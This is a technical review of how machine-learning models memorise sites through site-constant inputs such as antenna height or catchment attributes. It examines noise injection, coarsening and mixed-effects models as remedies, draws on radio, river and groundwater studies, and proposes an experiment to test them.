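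Better site descriptions may help more than additional sites. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried descriptors that large models compute from satellite and other geographic data, including the Google model used in the wildfire study. At 531 known American basins, the Google descriptors alone gave a median NSE of 0.779, compared with 0.781 for traditional attributes. A worldwide test used 3,434 basins in all and measured performance on basins treated as having no flow records. There, adding the new descriptors to the traditional attributes raised the median from 0.683 to 0.720. Both versions used the same number of basins, so the improvement came from the descriptors. The test at known basins showed no such improvement, as one would expect if any set of unique values is sufficient there.

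Antenna height is a single attribute that engineers can measure accurately. Additional masts would therefore cover its range much faster than additional wells cover the range of 18 environmental attributes, and a model could learn the real effect of height from fewer sites. But close matches in height help only to the extent that height matters. If it has no effect, as in the six-mast example, adding masts does not reduce the error from copying the mast closest in height.

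## What noise and coarsening do to an identifier, in theory

A model can use a real effect of height with only a rough figure for each mast, but it needs a more exact figure to recognise a particular mast. Blurring the heights might therefore keep the useful information and remove the detail that identifies the mast. Engineers can blur them by noise injection, which adds random numbers to an input during training, or by coarsening, which rounds or groups the values so that several sites share one.

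### Noise turns copying into averaging

Suppose that each time the training software uses a row, it adds a fresh random number to the height and leaves the outcome unchanged. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD t. A noisy height of 27 m may then come from the 25 m mast in one row and the 30 m mast in another. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* that a network can give only one output for each input, so least-squares training pushes it towards the average outcome for that input.

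Bayes' rule gives the probability that a noisy height z came from site i. If all sites have equal numbers of rows, it is

w_i = exp(−(z − h_i)²/2t²) / Σ_j exp(−(z − h_j)²/2t²)

The best prediction at z is the average of the site means, weighted by w_i. Noise injection therefore smooths across sites of similar height. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, derive the same formula and identify it as kernel regression, an older method of smoothing by weighted averages. An analyst could compute the averages directly instead of adding noise. When Koistinen and Holmstrom estimated a sine curve from 40 points, adding noise halved a network's squared error, and kernel regression had a lower error still.

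At a new site of height h, the model receives the true height and applies the weights for z = h. Its expected squared error is

τ²(1 + Σw_i²) + σ² + b²(h − Σw_i·h_i)²

The first term combines the new site's own effect with the old effects the model has averaged. The second is row noise. The third is squared bias, which arises if height has a real effect and the weighted average of the old heights differs from the new site's height.

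The table applies this to a new 36 m mast, with the six old masts at 15, 18, 22, 25, 30 and 40 m. The last column assumes that each metre of height changes the outcome by 0.6 dB, or about 5 dB per SD of height.

| Noise SD, t | Weight on the 40 m mast | RMSE, height has no effect | RMSE, 0.6 dB per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (copying) | 100% | 10.4 dB | 10.7 dB |
| 3 m | 75% | 9.7 dB | 9.8 dB |
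| 5 m | 55% | 9.4 dB | 9.4 dB |
| 10 m | 31% | 9.0 dB | 9.7 dB |
| Height removed | 17% | 8.8 dB | 11.0 dB |

If height has no effect, more noise is always better, and removing height is best. The weights add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when all six are equal, and removing height makes them equal.

Even then, for the 36 m mast, adding noise of 5 m works better than removing the height only if height changes the outcome by more than about 0.29 dB per metre. The flat-ground formula gives almost exactly that between 25 and 36 m, so the two methods would perform about equally. For a 28 m mast, the effect would have to exceed 0.93 dB per metre, because the mast is close to the average height of 25 m and ignoring its height causes little bias.

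The last column of the table also shows that too much noise can be as bad as too little. *Random Smoothing Regularization in Kernel Gradient Descent Learning* (2023) found the same U-shaped curve in its experiments, with the best amount of noise falling as the training set grew. For a site-constant feature, the relevant training-set size would be the number of sites.

Koistinen and Holmstrom warn that the amount of noise "cannot be selected blindly" and recommend cross-validation. One of their criteria leaves out a single row at a time, which would not work here because other rows from the same site have exactly the same height. In the six-mast example with no height effect, adding 5 m of noise raises the RMSE on a random split from 6.0 to 7.2 dB, so the amount of noise, like other settings, needs tuning on held-out sites.

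### Noise as a penalty on steep functions

A well-known result describes what small amounts of noise do. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the prediction g(h + noise) as a Taylor series and averaged over the noise. For a single input, minimising the squared error on noisy inputs is then approximately the same as minimising

mean squared error on clean inputs + t² × mean squared slope of g

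The noise therefore penalises functions that change steeply with height, and its variance sets the strength of the penalty. The expansion also produces a term involving the curvature of g. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, drop this term by assuming that the network fits every training outcome exactly. That assumption fails when rows from one mast differ by several decibels. Bishop's argument needs only that the prediction be close to the average outcome at each height.

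This penalty offers little protection against memorising sites. With a finite dataset, it applies only to the slope at the training heights. The copying tree's predictions change in steps between those heights, so its slope is zero at all six masts and the penalty is zero too. When the weights are calculated exactly, with noise of 1 m, the 40 m mast still contributes more than 99.9% of the prediction for the 36 m mast. Noise only begins to blend sites when its SD is comparable to the gaps between their heights.

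A straight line can't avoid the penalty in this way, because it has the same slope everywhere. The least-squares slope is the covariance of height and outcome divided by the variance of height. Independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average and adds t² to the variance, so it multiplies the slope by

Var(h) / (Var(h) + t²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and usually regard it as a nuisance caused by poor measurements. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, has a similar effect without adding random noise. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) proves that, for certain networks, training on very many noisy copies of each row is equivalent to training on the clean rows with a weighted ridge penalty and a modified activation function (the function each unit applies to its input).

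Shrinking the slope can help, because the estimated slope includes part of the old site effects as well as any real effect. Let B be the true effect of one SD of height and s the standard error of its estimate. If a line keeps a fraction k of its slope, the expected squared error from the slope, averaged over new masts with the same spread of heights, is k²s² + (1 − k)²B². This is smallest at k = B²/(B² + s²), which corresponds to

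t = (SD of height) × s/|B|

In the six-mast example, s is 2.45 dB and the SD of height is 8.2 m. A true effect of 5 dB would require noise of about 4 m, and an effect of 1 dB would require about 20 m. But B is unknown, and six sites give only a rough estimate of it.

If the shrinkage is too strong, predictions stay too close to the average. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* describes the same pattern in medical models whose inputs were less precise in the development data than in use. Their predicted risks were too moderate, as with underfitting. A radio model with this problem would adjust too little for unusually tall or short masts.

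### Hiding a site and keeping the slope

More noise makes neighbouring sites harder to tell apart, but it also obscures the effect of height. Suppose that two masts differ by 1 m in height, and that heights across the whole dataset have an SD of 3 m. Someone who sees one noisy height and guesses which of the two masts it came from will be wrong with probability Φ(−1/(2t)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the SD of the noise in metres. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

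| Noise SD, t | Wrong guesses | Difference between the two sites that a flexible model keeps | Slope that a straight line keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.6% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 m | 31% | 24% | 90% |
| 5 m | 46% | 1% | 26% |

The third column is calculated from the weights w_i, assuming the data contain only these two sites. Noise of 1 m looks like a good compromise because it removes about three-quarters of the stored difference between the neighbours but only a tenth of the slope.

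But this works only for sites with close neighbours in height. At the same noise level, a mast whose height is 6 m from the nearest other height would be misidentified about 0.1% of the time. In the Ofcom data, London's antenna is 8 m higher than all the others, so reaching the 31% rate would take noise of 8 m. The SD of height across the six cities that researchers usually use is 3 m, so a fitted straight line would keep only 12% of its slope at that noise level. No amount of noise can hide London while preserving most of the height effect, because London is the only source of information about that effect.

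The shape of the noise also matters, because bounded noise that is always smaller than half the gap between sites does nothing to stop memorisation. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, add noise of this kind to categories to correct importance scores in random forests. They number the categories and add a random amount between −δ and δ. The original category remains recoverable if δ is below 0.5, and they use 0.0001. Predictions hardly changed on 51 datasets, which is desirable for their purpose.

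Such noise can also make height look more important, because it creates many more possible splits on height, which fully grown trees use to fit the row noise. In one of Li and Melikechi's examples, a continuous input and a two-valued input affected the outcome equally, but the continuous one received two-thirds of the importance. Adding a little noise to the two-valued input made their shares equal. A little noise on antenna height would likewise tend to raise its importance score, even though the model could still identify every mast.

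An engineer could also apply noise to a finished model, without retraining it. *Learning Representations for Axis-Aligned Decision Forests through Input Perturbation* (2020) shows that averaging a tree's predictions over noisy inputs turns its steps into gradual transitions. With noise of 3 m, the copying tree's prediction for a 28 m mast would come 56% from the 30 m mast and 37% from the 25 m one. Training with the same noise gives 52% and 39%.

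### When noise leaves the identifier intact

The simplest mistake is to draw one random number per site and store it in the table. If the 25 m mast becomes 26.3 m in every row, the model can memorise 26.3 as easily as 25, because the value still identifies the site. The noise also weakens the relationship between the recorded heights and the outcome, so the model keeps the memorised site effects and loses some of the real effect of height. Bishop, and Reed and Marks, specify a new draw each time the model trains on a row.

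Noise that is enough to disguise a site when a model has one attribute may be too little when it has several. Suppose two sites differ in nine attributes, each scaled so that the difference equals 1 m of height, and each attribute receives independent noise with an SD of 1 m. The distance between the sites is then √9 = 3 m, and the rate of wrong guesses falls from 31% with one attribute to 7%. Tripling the noise SD would restore the 31% rate, but if each attribute has an SD of 3 m across sites, a straight-line fit would then keep 50% of each slope instead of 90%.

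Correlated attributes also make noise harder to use. Jacobsen and colleagues note that when data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, ordinary noise mostly pushes points off it. For site attributes, this produces unrealistic combinations, such as a cold climate at a low elevation, rather than the values of another real site. A model can also use one attribute to correct the noise in another. Jacobsen and colleagues propose noise that moves points along the surface, which makes the combinations more realistic but requires knowing or learning the surface's shape.

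Any clean input that reveals the height has the same effect. The Bonn forest received the distance and vertical angle between the two antennas as well as both heights. Trigonometry gives the height difference from the distance and angle, and adding the truck's height gives the gateway's height. If the forest learned even a rough version of this calculation, adding noise to the gateway's height alone would achieve little.

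In networks that read a time series, noise is much less effective if it is redrawn at every time step. Many of the river models receive the site attributes again with each day's weather. If the software draws new noise for each of 365 days, the network can average the draws, which reduces the noise's SD by a factor of √365, or about 19. Noise with an SD of 5 m then has the effect of noise with an SD of 0.26 m, and the rate of wrong guesses for two masts 1 m apart falls from 46% to 3%. To prevent this, the software can draw the noise once for each year-long sequence, use it on all 365 days, and draw again the next time the sequence comes up.

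### Coarsening and the number of sites per bin

Coarsening replaces the gradual weights with equal ones. If a bin contains m sites, a flexible model stores their average, so each has a weight of 1/m and sites in other bins have none. The expected squared error at a new site in that bin is

τ²(1 + 1/m) + σ² + squared bias

In the six-mast example with no height effect, this gives an RMSE of 10.4 dB for a bin with one site, 9.5 dB with two, 9.2 dB with three and 8.8 dB with all six. Most of the improvement comes from adding the first one or two other sites to the bin. Grouping the masts into three pairs by height gives an RMSE of 9.5 dB for the new 36 m mast, whether the effect of height is zero or 0.6 dB per metre. This RMSE is close to the result with 5 m of noise.

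Privacy researchers have a standard measure for this kind of grouping, called k-anonymity (Sweeney, 2002). A table about people that omits their names may still identify a person through a combination of other attributes, which Sweeney calls a quasi-identifier. In the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, six people had the state governor's birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his postal district. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times.

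Sweeney assumes that each row describes a different person. Measurement tables break this assumption, so the count has to be of sites rather than rows. The 25 m height would look extremely anonymous if we counted rows, because it occurs in 604,417 of Ofcom's, but it occurs at only one site, so k is 1. The smallest count matters because one isolated site is enough for the model to memorise a value. Bins 10 m wide, starting at 10 m, would pair up the first four of the six masts but leave the 30 m and 40 m masts each in a separate bin. Bins with equal numbers of sites avoid this, but they group masts that differ more in height.

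Binning also makes predictions jump at the boundaries between bins. If the three pairs have a boundary at 27.5 m, a 27 m mast is grouped with those of 22 and 25 m, and a 28 m mast with those of 30 and 40 m. The average height rises from 23.5 to 35 m. With a true effect of 0.6 dB per metre, that extra metre changes the prediction by 6.9 dB, apart from any difference in the stored site effects. Noise injection doesn't cause these jumps. However, coarsening can't be averaged away over time, because the network sees the same rounded value every day.

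Multiple attributes weaken coarsening as much as they weaken noise. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, supposes that each of d independent attributes is divided into ranges that each cover a fraction f of the data. A combination of one range from each attribute then covers only a fraction f^d. Even with f = 0.5, which reduces each attribute to "high" or "low", and a population of six billion, the chance that an occupied combination contains at least two people drops steeply as the number of attributes rises from about 25 to 35.

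Site data reach that point much sooner because there are so few sites. Splitting each of 18 independent attributes in half gives 262,144 combinations. Among the 667 German wells, only about one in 400 would share its combination with another. Real attributes are correlated, so more wells would match, but coarsening each column separately would probably still leave many identifiable.

Grouping sites by overall similarity guarantees at least k sites in each group, but the sites in a group may not be very similar. Aggarwal shows that with many independent attributes, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away, so merging even the closest pair discards much of the information. Choosing a few attributes with a plausible physical effect before coarsening would avoid much of this loss.

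### Modelling the site effect directly

Noise on height is an indirect way to express that two masts of the same height can have different results. A mixed-effects model includes that variation explicitly. It adds a random effect u_i for each site, assumes that these effects come from a distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and estimates τ² from the data. For a familiar site with n rows, the estimated effect is the site's average residual multiplied by

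nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

With both SDs at 6 dB, the model estimates a site's effect as half of the residual if the site has one row, and as 99.9% of the average residual if it has 1,000. It sets the effect to zero at a new site. In the six-mast example without height, its errors are 6.0 dB at familiar masts and 8.8 dB at new ones, almost the same as with the site code that falls back on the average. Neither noise nor coarsening can match both results, because each improves predictions at new sites by reducing accuracy at familiar ones.

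Height can stay in the model as a linear term. When every site has the same number of rows, the random effect does not change the estimated slope, but it gives the correct standard error, which is much larger. An analyst also needs this standard error to choose how much to shrink the slope. If the effect of height is linear, an unshrunk line has an RMSE of 9.4 dB for the 36 m mast, whatever the true slope. This equals the best result from noise in the table when height changes the outcome by 0.6 dB per metre, and it does not require choosing t. If height has no effect, heavy noise or removing height gives a lower error.

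A random effect can also improve the estimates of other inputs' effects. Zhang and colleagues predicted the length of intensive-care stays with models trained on 813 stays at ten hospitals. Adding a random effect for each training hospital reduced the mean squared error by 5.0% at 20 hospitals left out of training, and by 10.1% for new stays at the training hospitals. The researchers chose hospitals for their unusual average stays, so the typical gain is probably smaller. In their simulations with 200 rows from ten sites, the gain at new sites rose from 1% with three inputs to 17% with 50. The model has no estimate of a new site's own effect, so all of this gain comes from estimating the shared relationships more precisely.

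Random effects also work with flexible models, but only if the flexible part can't identify the site. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) describes a mixed-effects random forest, which proceeds as follows:

1. Set every site effect to zero.
2. Subtract the current site effects from the outcomes and train a forest on the result.
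3. Estimate the site effects and variances again from what the forest leaves unexplained.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

If antenna height is among the forest's inputs, the first forest can store most of each site's average under its height. The third step then has little left to attribute to the sites, so the estimated site effects stay close to zero and the forest keeps reproducing the stored averages. *Gradient Boosted Mixed Models* (2025) combines random effects with gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the remaining error. Any flexible method faces the same ambiguity between height and site if the trees can use height freely. It is safer to keep height out of the trees and give it a separate straight-line term, because a straight line can't store six arbitrary averages for six heights.

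## Experiments that add noise or coarsen the inputs

No published study appears to have trained a model on antenna heights that were noised, rounded or binned, and then scored it on held-out sites. The calculations in the previous section therefore have not been tested directly in radio. Researchers have added noise to other inputs, usually for other purposes, and some of those trials come close to such a test.

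Ofcom researchers Bocus and Lodhi found that purely data-driven models of the UK measurements generalised poorly, so they combined the neural network with a physical model of propagation. They report that this solved the problem and gave much better predictions than either approach alone. A physical model normally includes the effect of antenna height, so the network doesn't have to learn it from two heights. Bocus and Lodhi also quantised the terrain, surface and land-use profiles along each path, which is a kind of coarsening. But those profiles differ from row to row, so quantising them does not test whether coarsening can hide a site. Ofcom described further work in ITU's *Application of machine learning/artificial intelligence for modelling of radio-wave propagation* (2025), which only registered users can read.

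In the Indiana phone study, Mohamed and colleagues added simulated measurements to the training data and used SMOTE, which creates artificial rows at random points between similar existing ones. Together, these changes reduced the mean absolute error by up to 50% compared with training on real data alone, with the clearest gains in new environments. If SMOTE combines rows from two base stations, the artificial row has a height between theirs, which blurs the heights much as noise does. But the simulated data also covered far more ground than the real measurements, so the improvement is not evidence that blurring helps.

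### Noisy attributes for unseen rivers

In the closest trial, which concerns rivers, Xia (2026), *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, built a model from physical rules about how water moves between stores such as snow, soil and groundwater. A neural network sets the model's 35 parameters for each catchment, such as the capacity of its soil, from the catchment's attributes (21 in Britain, 27 in the United States and Australia).

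Xia left about 10% of the catchments on each continent out of training. In the United States and Australia, the model did worse on these than an entity-aware LSTM did. Xia suspected that the network was overconfident about the parameters of unseen catchments. To test this, Xia ran the model with 32 random draws of Gaussian noise added to all of a catchment's attributes, then averaged the predicted flows. The table gives the median NSE, with noise in units of each attribute's SD across catchments.

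| Noise SD | US, new | US, known | Britain, new | Britain, known | Australia, new | Australia, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.674 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.863 | 0.614 | 0.778 |
| 0.3 | 0.696 | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.853 | 0.672 | 0.780 |
| 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.830 | 0.708 | 0.760 |
| 1.0 | 0.658 | 0.672 | 0.742 | 0.789 | – | – |

Noise of 0.5 raised the median at new catchments by 0.03 in the United States and 0.09 in Australia, but lowered it at known catchments on all three continents. The theory predicts this trade-off and the drop at new catchments when the noise is too strong.

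The best amount of noise depended on the type of catchment. In the 22 arid US catchments that Xia held out, the median rose from 0.256 without noise to 0.343 at a noise level of 0.5 and 0.474 at 1.0, the highest level tested. In the other 46, it hardly changed up to 0.5 and then fell from 0.747 to 0.692. At a level of 1.0, half the variance of each noisy attribute is random, so the exact attributes probably did more harm than good in the arid catchments. In Britain, the overall median barely moved because noise of 0.5 raised the median from 0.43 to 0.59 in 22 groundwater-fed catchments but lowered it by 0.02 in the other 42.

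Adding noise did little to improve the worst predictions. Nine of the held-out US catchments had a negative NSE, and six of them stayed negative at every noise level. Most of the rain in these catchments never reaches the gauge. The attributes don't include this information, and blending the parameters of catchments with similar attributes can't supply it. At Castle Creek in the Black Hills, where water drains away into an aquifer, the model predicted 2.7 times the observed flow.

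These results are encouraging for adding noise, but they don't test whether it prevents memorising, because Xia trained every network with noise of 0.1 and varied the noise only at prediction time. Noise of 0.1 is almost certainly too small to hide a catchment. Apart from the nine failures, the held-out US catchments were typically about 1.3 SDs from the nearest training catchment. If the training catchments are about as far from one another, the previous section's formula gives practically no wrong guesses between neighbours with noise of 0.1, and about 10% wrong guesses with noise of 0.5.

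Xia also attributes the gain more to how the model produces its output than to memorising. Each set of parameters gives one series of flood peaks. When the right parameters are uncertain, averaging several possible series gives the lowest expected squared error, and the average is smoother than any one set of parameters can produce. Averaging three models trained from different random starts, without the extra noise, also raised the median at new catchments from 0.674 to 0.689 in the United States and from 0.614 to 0.640 in Australia. Xia points out that an LSTM predicts flow directly and can learn to output such an average by itself. A path-loss model also predicts its outcome directly, so it might gain less from noise than the river model did.

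Xia also did not test a version without attributes, which could not easily be done because the model needs them to set its parameters. The results therefore can't show whether noisy attributes are better than none. Xia measured the effect of each noise level on the held-out catchments themselves, so the best score is slightly optimistic. Xia recommends choosing the noise level using catchments held out within the training set.

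### Noise as a test for memorising

Kratzert and colleagues had earlier used noise to test whether a river model, their Entity-Aware LSTM, had simply memorised each of its 531 catchments. After training the network, they added Gaussian noise to the 27 catchment attributes at ten levels, from 0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations. With 50 random draws per catchment and level, this required 265,500 runs of each trained network. They tested only catchments that the network had trained on.

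The median NSE changed little at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, but fell from 0.71 without noise to 0.48 at a noise level of 1.0. The drop was much larger in the weakest catchments, with the 5th percentile falling from 0.34 to −0.94. Kratzert and colleagues argued that a network would fail abruptly if it had memorised each catchment by its exact attributes. Because performance declined smoothly, they concluded that the network had learned a smooth relationship between attributes and river behaviour.

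A smooth decline is weak evidence against memorising, because the accuracy of a model that only memorises can also decline smoothly. In the six-mast example, adding noise to the heights of familiar masts sometimes makes the copying model use the wrong site's average. Its RMSE rises from 6.0 dB with exact heights to 6.3 dB with 1 m of noise, 7.3 dB with 2 m, 8.3 dB with 4 m and 9.0 dB with 8 m (about one SD of height). The model switches abruptly from one site's average to another's, but averaging over many sites and noise draws hides this. The smooth input gate in Kratzert and colleagues' network makes an abrupt failure even less likely.

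At high noise, both models also do worse than models that never had the noisy inputs, which can happen when a model relies on inputs that are false. With 8 m of noise, the copying model has a higher RMSE than the 8.1 dB of a model that ignores height. Kratzert and colleagues describe their network's median of 0.48 at the highest noise level as roughly similar to that of a network without attributes, but that network's median was 0.59.

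The test shows that the network relied on the attributes, and roughly how precise they had to be. It cannot reduce that reliance, because the noise was added after training and left the network's weights unchanged. Given the exact attributes, the network still makes the same predictions as before at both old and new sites. Kratzert and colleagues also scored each noisy run separately, whereas Xia averaged the flows from 32 runs before scoring, which is probably one reason Xia's model lost less accuracy at known US catchments. Its median score there fell from 0.765 to 0.672 at the same noise level.

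In *Geometrical Features Based-mmWave UAV Path Loss Prediction Using Machine Learning*, Hussain, Bacha and colleagues (2024) analysed how sensitive radio path-loss models for drones are to noise in their inputs.

### Noise during training, for faulty maps

One radio study did add noise during training, but its purpose was to cope with inaccurate maps. Jaensch, Yapar and colleagues (2026), in *Radio Map Prediction from Noisy Environment Information and Sparse Observations*, predicted signal strength across furnished rooms. They generated 3,601 rooms by computer, put a transmitter at five positions in each, and calculated the correct signal map for every position. They then made ten faulty copies of each room, moving the transmitter and the furniture by an average of 0.5 m. The network was trained on faulty rooms paired with the correct signal maps, and it also received the true signal strength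 at up to 20% of the locations in the room.

When the test rooms had similar faults, this training reduced the error by up to 25% compared with training on accurate rooms. When the test rooms were accurate, the network trained on faulty rooms was less precise than the one trained on accurate rooms. The network trained on accurate rooms also did as well or better when the faults in the test rooms averaged 0.25 m, so the noise helped only when the faults were larger.

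The researchers also took measurements in a real room, where they put up a whiteboard that blocked the direct signal to some areas. Their noise-trained network had an RMSE of 2.1 dB when its map omitted the whiteboard and 1.3 dB when the map included it. The study's abstract compares the 2.1 dB with the errors of ray tracing and simple interpolation, which were 2.3 to 3.1 dB. However, a network that used no map had an error of 1.7 dB, so in this room leaving out the faulty map worked better than training the network to tolerate it. The test covered only one room and one transmitter, so this may not hold elsewhere, but it shows why experiments that add noise to an input also need to test a model without that input.

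Tolerating wrong inputs is a different problem from predicting at new sites. In the room study, the recorded transmitter position is wrong when the network is in use, so training with similar errors prepares the network for them. At a new mast, the recorded height is usually right, so noise can help only by blending the effects the model learned for the old sites.

The two purposes therefore call for different amounts of noise. Noise meant to help a model tolerate errors should match the accuracy of the records. If surveyors measure mast heights to within 10 cm, the noise should be about 10 cm, which is too little to blend masts whose heights differ by 3 m. Blending those masts would require noise of the order of metres, however accurate the records are.

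Many networks already train with another kind of noise, dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. The German groundwater network used 10% dropout after every layer except the output. Random integers still improved its score at known wells and worsened it at new ones, so this amount of dropout did not prevent memorising. Heudorfer and colleagues did not compare different amounts, and stronger dropout might have had more effect.

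### Coarser soil classes that still identify wells

Heudorfer and colleagues also deliberately used a coarser input in the groundwater study. They chose a simplified national soil map with 23 classes over the detailed version with more than 550 because, with only 108 wells, the detailed map would have made it impossible for wells to share soil classes. They did not train a network with the detailed map, so the effect of this choice on the score is unknown.

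Simplifying the soil map from 550 classes to 23 would leave few wells identifiable by soil class alone. In a rough calculation that assumes all classes are equally common and wells fall into them independently, about 82% of the 108 wells would have a soil class to themselves with 550 classes, but fewer than 1% would with 23. However, the network also received a land-cover category with 11 possible values. That gives 253 combinations of soil class and land cover, and about 65% of the wells would have a unique combination. The real percentages would be lower because classes are unequal in size and related to one another, but the network had 16 more attributes to distinguish the wells. Some of these, such as average rainfall, are continuous measurements that could identify most wells on their own.

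Coarsening one column therefore left the wells about as identifiable as before. This fits Heudorfer and colleagues' finding that the environmental attributes worked no better than random integers at known wells.

The random integers are better evidence on coarsening than the soil map. Each integer takes only ten values, so on average about 11 wells share each value, and no single column can identify a well. Nine such columns together still improved the score at known wells. Nine unrelated site attributes, each rounded to ten levels, would identify sites just as well.

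A related approach is to compress the inputs into fewer numbers. *Machine Learning-based Urban Canyon Path Loss Prediction using 28 GHz Manhattan Measurements* (2022) combined "aggressive feature compression" with simple prediction models and tested them on streets left out of training. Fewer inputs give a model fewer ways to identify a place, but one precise number is enough if it differs from street to street. For streets unlike those in the training data, the paper recommends adjusting the model with a few local measurements.

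### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train the same path-loss model on the same sites with different versions of the height column, then score each version separately on new rows from those sites and on held-out sites.

| Height in the training data | What the version would show |
|---|---|
| Exact | How the model performs without any treatment |
| Deleted | Whether height is worth including |
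| Shuffled between sites | How much harm comes from copying alone |
| New noise each time the model uses a row, at four levels | Whether noise works, and how much is best |
| One noisy value per site, never redrawn | Whether the redrawing matters |
| Binned, with two, four or eight sites per bin | Whether coarsening works |

Adding noise succeeds only if it gives lower error at the held-out sites than both keeping the exact heights and deleting the height column, since deletion is simpler and might work better. Binning should meet the same standard. If error at the held-out sites kept falling up to the highest noise level, that would suggest that height carries no useful information in those data and that deleting it is best.

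The experimenter would have to treat every column that reveals the height, such as the vertical angle in the Bonn data, in the same way, and first check how well a classifier can identify the site from the remaining columns. They should choose the noise level and bin size on sites held out within the training data, and use other sites for the final test, so that these choices don't bias the final scores.

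The main obstacle is the number of sites. The model from the six-mast example gives an estimate of how many are needed if height has no effect, each site has plenty of rows and the training data contain many sites. Suppose that noise makes the model average m old sites with equal weight. At each held-out site, compare its squared error with that of a model without height. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of held-out sites has to be about

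8 × (2 + 4m)

The experiment needs about 50 sites to detect full copying (m = 1). If noise blends four sites, the remaining harm is smaller and harder to detect, so the experiment needs about 140. Sites can take turns being held out, so the same sites can be used for both training and testing. However, the training sets then overlap, so the errors aren't fully independent and the experiment may need more sites.

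The public radio data described so far fall well short of this, with seven sites from Ofcom and eight gateways in Bonn. Mobile operators hold suitable data, since a national network has thousands of masts, and phones report signal strength from all of them. Simulation is another option, but it may leave out the unexplained differences between real sites, and without those a model has little to memorise.

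A groundwater version of the experiment would be much easier to run, because Heudorfer and colleagues have published their code and the data for all 108 wells. They have already tested exact, random and deleted attributes. Their held-out test uses ten groups of wells and ten random starts, so each new way of altering the attributes would take 100 training runs. Testing four noise levels, three degrees of coarsening and one version with fixed noise would take 800. Their network receives the attributes once for each year-long sequence of weather, rather than every week, so it couldn't average out the noise within a sequence. But the wells have 18 attributes rather than one, so the best amount of noise for them would be a poor guide to the best amount for antenna height.
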